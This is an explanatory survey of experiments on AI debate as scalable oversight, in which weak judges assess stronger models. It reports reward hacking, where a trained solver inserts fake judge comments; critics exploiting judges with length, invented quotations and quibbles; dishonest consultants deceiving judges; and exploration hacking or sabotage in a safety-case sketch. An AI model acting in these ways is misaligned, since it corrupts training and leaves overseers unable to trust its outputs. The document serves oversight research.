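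Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. On average, debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story, or fewer than a thousand characters. Consultants quoted more in each round and revealed 5.8%, but their judges learned less. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal a key passage that an opposing debater would have had every reason to quote.

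The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text as people did. It also argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

Michael and colleagues also surveyed participants after each debate and studied why judges went wrong, but they didn't test whether a judge could retell the story or explain the winning answer. They let each person judge only one question about each story, to stop information leaking from one debate to another. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant they couldn't test understanding simply by asking the judge a second question about the same story.

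### Choosing the most persuasive argument

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied what happens as language models become more persuasive debaters. The judge never saw the story and read at most 900 words of argument over three rounds. The strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument. Another model, without knowing which answer was correct, picked the version most likely to convince the judge.

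| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model without the story | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The figures for people come from 21 trained judges, who made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The judges' reported confidence was more accurate after debates than after consultancies. In a variant, they could question the debaters between rounds, but this didn't make their judgments any more accurate. Khan and colleagues used the judges' written explanations to select reliable judges and to study mistakes, but did not measure what the judges had understood. Each story again appeared only once.

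The most common cause of a wrong verdict in a debate was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen poor quotations.

### What a quotation settles

The debaters in this study could mark a passage as a quotation. A program labelled the quotation verified if it matched the story exactly and unverified if it didn't, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Model judges sometimes believed the unverified ones anyway. Khan and colleagues say their results hold only where debaters can supply this kind of evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who had never seen the real one couldn't tell.

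A verified quotation, like the primality test on 99, lets the judge confirm a small fact without knowing the rest, which fits the theory well. But in the theory, the debaters narrow their dispute to one claim and the judge rules on that, whereas the judges in the story experiments read the whole transcript and weighed two short cases against each other.

Khan and colleagues gave a GPT-4-Turbo judge three versions of the debates to find out which part of the transcript helped. The judge did best with quotations alone, worse with quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. They concluded that free text helps the debater defending the wrong answer. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find that format more natural.

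This agrees with what Parrish and colleagues had found with human judges. It also raises the possibility that debate helps mainly because two debaters with opposite goals search a long text and find the passages that matter. That would still be useful. The goals have to be opposite because, as the consultancies show, a lone adviser can leave out the passage that decides the question. But finding a passage is different from settling a hard argument like those of the physics debaters, who had no passage to find.

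### Training debaters to win

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* provides the clearest test of what the replies contribute. Samuel Arnesen and two colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to debate QuALITY questions over two turns. The model wrote two versions of a speech, and they estimated from the judge's verdicts how much each version helped, then trained the model to prefer the better one. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that had not read the story. Before they trained the judge on earlier verdicts, mostly by people, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants are right only half of the time.

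Training the model to debate raised its win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points on 433 questions that the model had not trained on. Training consultants in the same way didn't make the judge more accurate. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as many words, while the consultants learned to quote less and repeat themselves.

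The researchers then compared several ways of presenting the two sides, averaging over the stages of training:

| Setup | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One adviser's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately, then the two verdicts are averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

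Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant. Seven of those points came from letting the judge hear both sides and compare them, and at most two came from the debaters' replies to each other. Even those two may have come from a difference in training, since the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates.

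The 2018 proposal relied on refutation, so this result is awkward for it. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that either the models didn't refute each other in a meaningful way or the judge didn't benefit when they did. An eight-billion-parameter model may be bad at rebuttal. Like the earlier experiments, this one measured the judge's verdict and confidence. Because the judge was a model, the experiment couldn't test a person's understanding.

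### Does the truth have the advantage?

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, and it is tempting to conclude that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. They held a tournament among 20 debaters built from four language models and gave each debater two Elo ratings, the kind of rating used in chess. One rating, E_C, was for arguing for the correct answer and the other, E_I, for arguing for the wrong one. If two copies of the same debater meet, the copy with the correct answer should win with probability

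1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400))

If the ratings are equal, this is 50%. If the debater is 100 points stronger with the correct answer, it is 64%, and with a lead of 200 points it is 76%. The debaters were generally stronger with the correct answer, and the lead grew as their overall rating rose. More persuasive consultants, in contrast, made the judge less accurate, because selecting for persuasiveness improved the dishonest ones most. It is therefore hard to attribute the debate result to a failure of this selection to produce better liars. Khan and colleagues call the result "weak evidence" that debate between perfect players would produce the truth.

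This claim should stay weak because the questions came from a part of QuALITY in which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the correct answer and rated it unambiguous. The story therefore supported the honest debater in nearly every debate. Better debaters were better at finding that support, and they used more and longer verified quotations. On a question where the evidence is mixed or the true answer is counterintuitive, extra skill might help the dishonest debater as much as the honest one.

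The models had also received training that encouraged honesty, and they often conceded when Khan and colleagues assigned them a wrong answer. The researchers reduced this by choosing the most tempting wrong answers and adjusting the instructions, but they say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Arnesen and colleagues also think the trend is ambiguous among the strongest debaters, and that the comparison with consultancy was too easy because the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

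Even a clear trend would cover only the range of skill in the tournament, and picking the best of 16 arguments is far from optimal play. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found the obfuscated arguments only after they had closed off easier ways to cheat. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy, and that their high accuracy may come partly from mistakes by the dishonest side.

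### Missing facts and missing concepts

Parrish and colleagues described two situations in which people can't easily find an answer. The text may require expert knowledge, or it may be so long that finding the answer would take too much time. They chose to study the second situation, and the later QuALITY experiments also used long texts.

The judge in these experiments is therefore missing facts. They know what a ship, a master and a bounty hunter are, and could learn the rest by reading the story. People who read it without a time limit answer about 89% of the hard questions correctly. Michael and colleagues penalized judges for extra rounds because debaters with unlimited rounds might reveal the entire story, leaving the judge with no facts missing.

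The iceberg puzzle is different because the question gives the judge all the facts about the ice, the bubble and the water, so the debaters have nothing to reveal. The judge lacks the concept of displacement and can't tell that Alice is using the word in two ways. Similarly, the inventor's boss can look under the floor for a battery, but can't find out what energy is by looking.

Suppose a QuALITY story described a wheel that turned for a year without fuel, and the question was whether the wheel could power a city forever. A debater could quote the sentence about the wheel, and the program would confirm to the judge that the story contained it. The judge would still need some physics to know what follows from that sentence.

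The story experiments give good evidence that a judge who lacks facts can often rule correctly after seeing a small part of the text. But the judge could understand everything in the stories, given time, so the experiments give little evidence about a judge who lacks concepts and can't settle the disagreement between Shah and bhauth. Khan and colleagues note that future models may surpass their judges in reasoning as well as in access to information. Such models may also have learned things in training that they can't support with a quotation, which is close to bhauth's case of a critic with no authority to cite.

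Some of the 2026 experiments create a gap between debater and judge without hiding any text. Carro and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, debate scientific and technological developments before weaker models and people without the relevant expertise. They argue that a general difference in ability captures more than a difference in access to a document. Some of their questions still depend on facts, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, so missing text can't explain a wrong verdict.

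## Experiments in which a weaker model judges work it can see

When the judge can read the whole problem, a debate has to make up for the judge's weaker ability rather than for text it cannot see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, tested both situations. In three of its nine sets of questions, the judge could not see an article that the debaters had read, as in the QuALITY studies. In five others, including school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science, the judge and the debaters saw the same text. The ninth set added images. Copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for a right and a wrong answer, and four different models served as judge in separate runs.

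Debate beat consultancy on every kind of question. But the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half of the time, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes consultancy an easy baseline. Direct answering was a harder one. On the questions that hid nothing, the outcome depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
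| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates, while Gemini Pro 1.5 had no gap in ability for a debate to bridge. They consider the two judges of intermediate ability the most informative, and those showed a small benefit or none.

Judges did no better, and sometimes did worse, when asked to reason step by step before ruling. The researchers suspect that weak judges then trusted their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better reasoning. They also suspect that models have little practice at judging arguments, because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly.

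In a more realistic variant of the experiment, the adviser argued for the answer it believed. On the questions that hid nothing from the judge, the adviser, Gemini, picked the right answer 84% of the time. When it advised the judge alone, the judge found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. A judge who always agreed with such an adviser would be right 84% of the time but would reward every mistake. When a second debater argued against Gemini's choice, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Overall accuracy was no higher than with the adviser alone, so accuracy alone doesn't show the improvement in catching wrong answers, which matters most in training.

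### A widening gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the capability gap between an overseen model and its weaker overseer grows. They tested many models as debaters and as judges and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. They compared these ratings with each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chat answers.

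On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common false beliefs, a model's rating as a judge rose with its general ability, but its rating as a debater stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected this because the same model argues both sides, so a better liar also faces a better opponent. The pattern was similar on two other question sets, but on a fourth, neither rating changed much.

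They also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every check has to succeed, so two checks that each succeed 80% of the time both succeed only 64% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points, at which the Elo formula has the stronger player winning ten games out of eleven, the fitted ratings predict that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. The predicted rates for the other three tests, which included finding a hidden backdoor in code, were between 9.4% and 13.5%. Guessing almost never succeeds in those tests, so debate's higher rate doesn't show that it is a better method of oversight.

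The 51.7% figure is an extrapolation from fitted lines, and the models had no training in debate. Still, it suggests that an opponent of equal strength doesn't help much if the judge is too far behind the debaters to use what the opponent says.

### A proposer and a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal let both debaters take the side they believed. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it. A critic, played by the same model, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

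The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems from the CodeContests+ collection and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A program can check both kinds of answer, so the researchers could tell when the judge was wrong.

They scored judges with a measure called macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. For one kind of solution, say the wrong ones, the F1 score is

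F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Here a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct solution that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong solution that it approves. The score for correct solutions works the same way with approval and rejection swapped. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct and two judges rule on them:

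| | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Accuracy | F1, correct | F1, wrong | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Tells some apart | 55 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 70% | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Both judges are right 70% of the time, but a system can't learn anything about correctness from the first, because the system gets the same reward whatever it writes.

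Elasky and his co-authors tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge:

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2, not significant |
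| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges endorsed fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed roughly the same. The researchers consider endorsing a wrong solution the worse error in training because it teaches a system that flawed reasoning earns a reward, whereas rejecting a correct solution only withholds one.

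The first gain in the table is partly due to the prompt. A simpler prompt improved the Qwen judge's performance without a critic, so the gain from adding one shrank to 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the more reliable figure. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with that prompt. Extra computing doesn't explain the gain on code, because replacing the critic with a second independent adviser didn't help as much.

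### Checking an objection or reporting it

A contest problem might ask for the largest total of any run of one or more neighbouring numbers in a list. Suppose the proposer's program starts its best total at zero and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. The critic says the program fails on the list −3, −1, −2. The right answer is −1, but the program returns 0.

The judge can follow the program through three numbers and see that the critic is right. This takes some knowledge of code and of what the program is supposed to do, but not the ability to write a correct program or think of the failing list. Like the claim that 99 is prime, the objection reduces a question about every possible list to one small calculation.

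A judge could also handle the objection badly, by noting that the proposer says the program covers every case, that the critic says it doesn't, and that the proposer gave the longer explanation. Elasky and his co-authors call this treating the critic's view as testimony. Judges often did this in the two pairings that gained nothing. The gpt-oss judge ran its own check in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts they reviewed when there was no critic, and in 16% to 31% when there was one. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. In the other three pairings, judges checked in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic.

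By their account, debate therefore helps only if the critic is better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two pairings without a gain, as the critic was no better than the judge. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough for debate to help.

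The experiment can't show which part of the condition matters more, because it has only five pairings and both parts held or failed together in each. The researchers call the condition a hypothesis that their results support. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the result differently in a forum summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, writing that debate helped once the judge was above a capability threshold. The table shows that this threshold can't be skill at the task itself, because Gemini 3 Flash benefited from debate despite solving only one puzzle in eight, while gpt-oss-20B solved most of its contest problems and did not benefit.

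The importance of checking seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that step-by-step reasoning didn't help judges, but the two results may concern different kinds of reasoning. A weak judge who tries to solve a hard problem from scratch will often get it wrong and may then reject good arguments. Checking one named input is much easier. The judges in 2024 were also much weaker models.

Judges in the successful pairings ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so they did about as well as the critic itself. This is useful when the critic gives its true assessment. These critics had not been trained to win, though, and a critic rewarded for persuading the judge might use the judge's trust to mislead it.

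### One objection was enough

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three pairings that gained, judges did as well when they saw only the solution and the critic's opening as when they read the whole debate, and they reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three.

The critic has read the solution, so its opening is already an answer, and it resembles the single-step check. This is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems against a theory in which the truth emerges because debaters answer each other. The theorems need further rounds when the judge can't yet settle the point Bob has named. A list of three numbers needs no further splitting, and if a program fails on it, the proposer has no honest reply that would save the program.

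The result might not hold for harder material. A lawyer's objection to a contract could depend on a disputed reading of a clause, and the judge might need to hear both readings. These models also had no training in debate, so their rebuttals may have been poor. Elasky et al. add that rebuttals could still be useful in training even if they don't change the verdict in a test.

### Training against a weaker judge

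The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues adds the training that these tests leave out. They rewarded a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash for winning, and observed what it learned to do to the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

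Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. This is reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit errors in the process that rewards it. The solver began adding comments to its solutions that were made to look like remarks by the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The judge had largely stopped checking the solutions, as the gpt-oss judge did when a critic took part.

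With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver did not pick up these habits.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| A program that knows the answers | 77.3% |

The program that has the answer key shows roughly the best that training could have achieved. Debate closed 45% of the gap between the first figure and the last, or about two points of accuracy. The researchers consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, nobody could tell when a solver had passed its peak, so a method that works only if training stops at the right moment is of little use.

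In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably end with players exploiting the judge unless designers restrict them. They set limits of 50 to 150 words, which worked but left less room to explain subtle errors. Such a limit would be a serious obstacle if the judge lacked a concept, since a critic can hardly explain what energy is in 150 words.

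Even with the limit, the critic began quibbling over the wording of problems, such as whether "number" meant a real or a complex number, though this rarely won it most of the judge's votes. Under one version of its instructions, which told it to confirm correct solutions, it often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because the reward influenced it more than the instructions did. This effect sometimes helped the researchers. When they instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training for reward soon taught it to ignore that instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

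### A judge who cannot do the problem

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. This time the solver learned best when it could rebut the critic, next best with a critic alone, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, it was nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge with a critic alone. This supports the explanation that further rounds help when the judge can't settle the critic's point.

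The debates were often bad. Without a rebuttal, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. With a rebuttal, the solver replied in capital letters and accused the critic of various faults, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

In another experiment, the researchers froze the solver and used the answer key to reward the critic for classifying solutions correctly, which it learned to do accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. The critic could learn which solutions were wrong but had trouble convincing the judge, whereas the honest debater in the physics debates couldn't find the flaw.

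Part of the difficulty in this study is that the judge had to say whether the final answer was right, and a solution can contain a bad step and still end with the right number. In the functor dispute, Alice lost once the judge saw that one of her claims was false. Here, a judge who accepts the critic's objection may still have to work out the answer alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that judging the final answer gives up some of the advantage the theory promises, because checking one step is much easier than solving the problem.

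Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment that Wells and others ran at about the same time, with a worse outcome. The solver's accuracy improved, but the critic learned to exploit the weaker judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the easier problems in that study. The starting model could already solve most of them, and they think this led Wells and others to handicap it by restricting its reasoning. Testing that explanation would take another experiment, but in both studies the critic exploited the weak judge when the rules allowed it.

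### Mistakes that training can find

Each reward in the training study was an average of eight verdicts, which reduces the effect of random errors. If a judge is wrong at random one time in five on every kind of solution, correct solutions earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so training still rewards correct solutions more. Another judge might be right about 95% of current solutions but always approve one that declares the problem flawed. That judge is more accurate but much worse for training, because a solver could earn the full reward on every problem by declaring it flawed.

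Judges tend to err by approving wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, about 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors were of this kind. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater exploited a cognitive bias, and 63% of 188 human judges sided with that debater. Another eight judges based their decisions on inconsistencies in the debate, and only two of them chose that debater. That group is too small to prove much, but the result fits the finding that judges do better when they check specific claims. Thirteen judges alluded to a bias in their explanations, and eight of them still sided with the debater who exploited one.

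Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards whatever the judge reliably gets wrong. In the abstract of a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy. A jury helps if its members make different mistakes, but voting can make things worse if they share a bias. For example, if a question fools 70% of people, a majority of three jurors will be wrong about 78% of the time.

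*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 forum post, proposes debate rules meant to tolerate a judge's errors. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may tamper with some of the judge's answers, so Alice needs an argument that would hold up despite a few wrong rulings, no matter which ones. This requirement is close to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

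### What a safety case asks of the judge

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, of the kind that engineers write for aircraft or nuclear plants. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, drafted one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The developer would train the agent by debate and continue training it while it works. The argument needs four claims:

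1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. The agent doesn't become significantly less honest once it is in use.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

The judge matters most for the second claim. In the sketch, a model that imitates people decides the debates. It can make random errors, which should average out over training, but its systematic errors must stay below some limit. People must therefore be reliable judges of the small claims that the debates end on, and the model must imitate them faithfully. Nobody has to understand the agent's research as a whole.

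The UK AI Security Institute expects this to be among the hardest parts of the case. Developers could run trial debates in mathematics and compare people's verdicts with the correct answers, but good results there might not carry over to questions without known answers. The institute's sketch leaves out questions that depend on value judgments, on which it expects people to be more biased. The institute also suggests that future rules might let debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge.

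Judging the small claims competently may not be enough either. In its sketch, the institute warns that a debater might define a term differently from one claim to the next, as with the iceberg's displacement. Judges who see only the final claims might never notice. Cross-examination guards against this but prover-estimator debate doesn't, so the institute hopes a later protocol will combine them. It also warns that some truths might be knowable only through hunches built on many examples, which is close to the doubt bhauth raised with Shah.

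### What training actually finds

The theorems don't establish the safety case's first claim, which is about the debaters, because they only describe play at equilibrium. Shah, who worked on both of the Google DeepMind studies, has pointed out that the theorems often show that honesty is always a winning strategy, but not that it is the only one. He has also said that, in practice, what reinforcement learning finds clearly differs from equilibrium behaviour.

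In the training study, Kenton and colleagues checked whether learning had settled by pairing each version of the solver with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through and the solver at about 40%, and the two did not cycle between strategies. But players can settle on strategies that are far from the best available, and the answer-key experiment showed that the critic could recognise wrong solutions far more reliably than it learned to in ordinary debate training.

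The safety case sketch describes a more deliberate version of this problem, which it calls exploration hacking. A model might avoid trying certain arguments so that training never reinforces them. Both debaters are copies of one model, so both might avoid the same good objection, perhaps to keep people from learning of it. One proposed test is to keep the solver fixed and train the critic further. If the solver's reward barely falls, that is evidence the solver had not been holding back. UK AISI says it doesn't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

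Searching harder for winning strategies helps only if the judge rewards the right ones. The critic that wrote at ever greater length already had a good strategy for winning, because its judge favoured length. More training against the same judge would have made it better at winning that way.

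## Whether human judges learn more than the verdict

A judge who has understood a debate should be able to answer a related question that the debaters never discussed. The story experiments did not test this, but Carro and colleagues did, with human judges, in a study accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2026.

### A second question on the same subject

The researchers chose ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as controlled nuclear fusion, bioprinted organs and mirror-image molecules. For each, they wrote a true general claim, a false one, and ten matching pairs of narrower claims. On supersonic aircraft, the true general claim is that people have built them, and the false one is that nobody has done so reliably. In one narrower pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights,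 and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when such flights seemed unworkable.

Each participant first chose between the two general claims, so the researchers could keep the numbers of people with true and false beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between two narrower claims and said how confident they were. Some read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three short speeches, and others questioned a single consultant. Afterwards they chose again. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers kept 507 responses after removing those from people who had rushed or failed an attention check.

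The debaters had to make every argument fit the matching general claim, so the one defending the false account of American policy also had to deny that supersonic airliners worked. This made it possible to ask some judges a different question from the one debated. After a debate about American policy, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge now convinced that supersonic airliners had carried passengers could work out the likely answer.

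| What the judge did | Judges | Right before | Right after | Confidence before and after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant, then answered the same question | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 57 → 73 | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered the same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 | .028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.56% | 58.43% | 53 → 57 | 1.0 |

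A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. The researchers raised each p-value to account for the number of tests they ran.

On the same question, 19 of the 92 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one after a debate, and only 4 switched the other way. People who began with the false general belief gained most, going from 20% right to 44%. But overall accuracy after the debates was still modest at 57.6%, or 53 correct answers. If 92 people answered by tossing coins, they would get 46 right on average and 53 or more about 9% of the time. The debates mostly undid the effect of a false starting belief, and they did so without the false confidence that consultancy produced by making judges much surer but no more accurate.

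Carro and colleagues' data do not establish their claim that the benefit "transfers across related subtopics". They asked different questions before and after the debate, so they couldn't count who had changed their mind. Instead, they tested whether the score of 58.43% was better than guessing, and it wasn't significantly better. The plausible range for the true figure is 49% to 67%.

They also point out that judges did about equally well after the debate on either question. The margin of error is wide, though, and judges answering the debated question could really have been 13 points better. The two groups also differed by nine points before anyone read a debate, more than the eight points the second group seemed to gain. If the true figure is about 58%, reliably telling it apart from guessing would take roughly three times as many judges. Some learning may well have carried over, but this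 experiment was too small to show it.

Even with a clear result, the test would have measured only part of understanding. In each pair of narrow claims, one fits the story in which the technology exists and the other fits the story in which it doesn't. A judge who remembers only which debater they believed can pick the matching claim without knowing why the United States banned the flights, or what was plausible about the losing side's account. The test still comes closer to measuring understanding than a repeated verdict does. Carro and colleagues say that nobody had explored the question before.

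### Judges who were told what to believe

The study also used language models as judges, with mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe, most of the commercial models already answered most questions correctly before the debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

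To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers then told each model to hold either the true or the false general belief. After debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60%, and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed on average, but it rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one.

The gap between the two groups of judges widened on the related question. Judges with the true belief were right 89% of the time before the debate and 96% on the related question afterwards, while those with the false belief went from 15% to 6%. The models carried their starting belief over to the new question, whether it was true or false. A test of this kind therefore has to reward correct answers, because a judge can apply a mistaken belief just as consistently as a true one.

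The instructions may explain part of this. They told the model to answer from its assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. Different models may have handled that conflict differently. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief.

The researchers also had human judges discuss the debates in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. The judges' accuracy was 63.0% before talking and 62.2% afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Voting worked better than discussion. When the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate.

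Panels of language models produced a more worrying result. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven showed the same pattern. The researchers say this could challenge the 2018 proposal's premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

The evidence for that is weak. When different models sat on the same panel, the pattern reversed. With seven judges, those in the minority abandoned a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and a right one 11.1% of the time. People in the human groups switched from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. The judges with false beliefs may simply have followed their instructions more stubbornly. A panel also doesn't reward its members for exposing mistakes, and debate relies on that reward.

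### Changing minds about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example about whether homemade cloth masks filter the air less well than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued from scientific sources, and the judges could question them. The study covered 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

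| Judges | Before and after a debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges started out almost equally accurate, so a person's general outlook was a poor predictor of whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. Mainstream judges' accuracy rose seven points with debate and fell about as much with consultancy. When a consultant wrongly contradicted a mainstream judge who had started with the right answer, the judge kept it only 40% of the time. For sceptics, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

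Rahman and colleagues measured, as a separate result, how far each person's confidence moved towards the truth. Becoming surer of a right answer and becoming less sure of a wrong one both counted as progress. After debates, sceptics and mainstream judges both moved about 15 points towards the truth. After consultancy, sceptics moved 7 points towards it, which could be chance, and mainstream judges moved 13 points away.

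However, consultancy changed more answers. Among mainstream judges, 38% switched after talking to a consultant, compared with 24% after a debate. Much of the benefit of debate was that judges who were already right kept their answers, so counting only changed minds would have made consultancy look more effective.

A person can change a belief about masks because they now see what the evidence shows, or because one side cited a journal and sounded sure. The belief scores can't distinguish between these reasons. The main results concern accuracy, confidence and changes of answer, but each judge also wrote a justification for the final answer. Checking whether it described the evidence fairly would have been a small step towards measuring understanding.

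### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Some researchers aim to train models to write answers that readers can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied this using school mathematics problems with known answers. They call a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any mistake. In practice, they treat a model's output as legible to people if people accept the correct solutions and are not fooled by similar-looking wrong ones.

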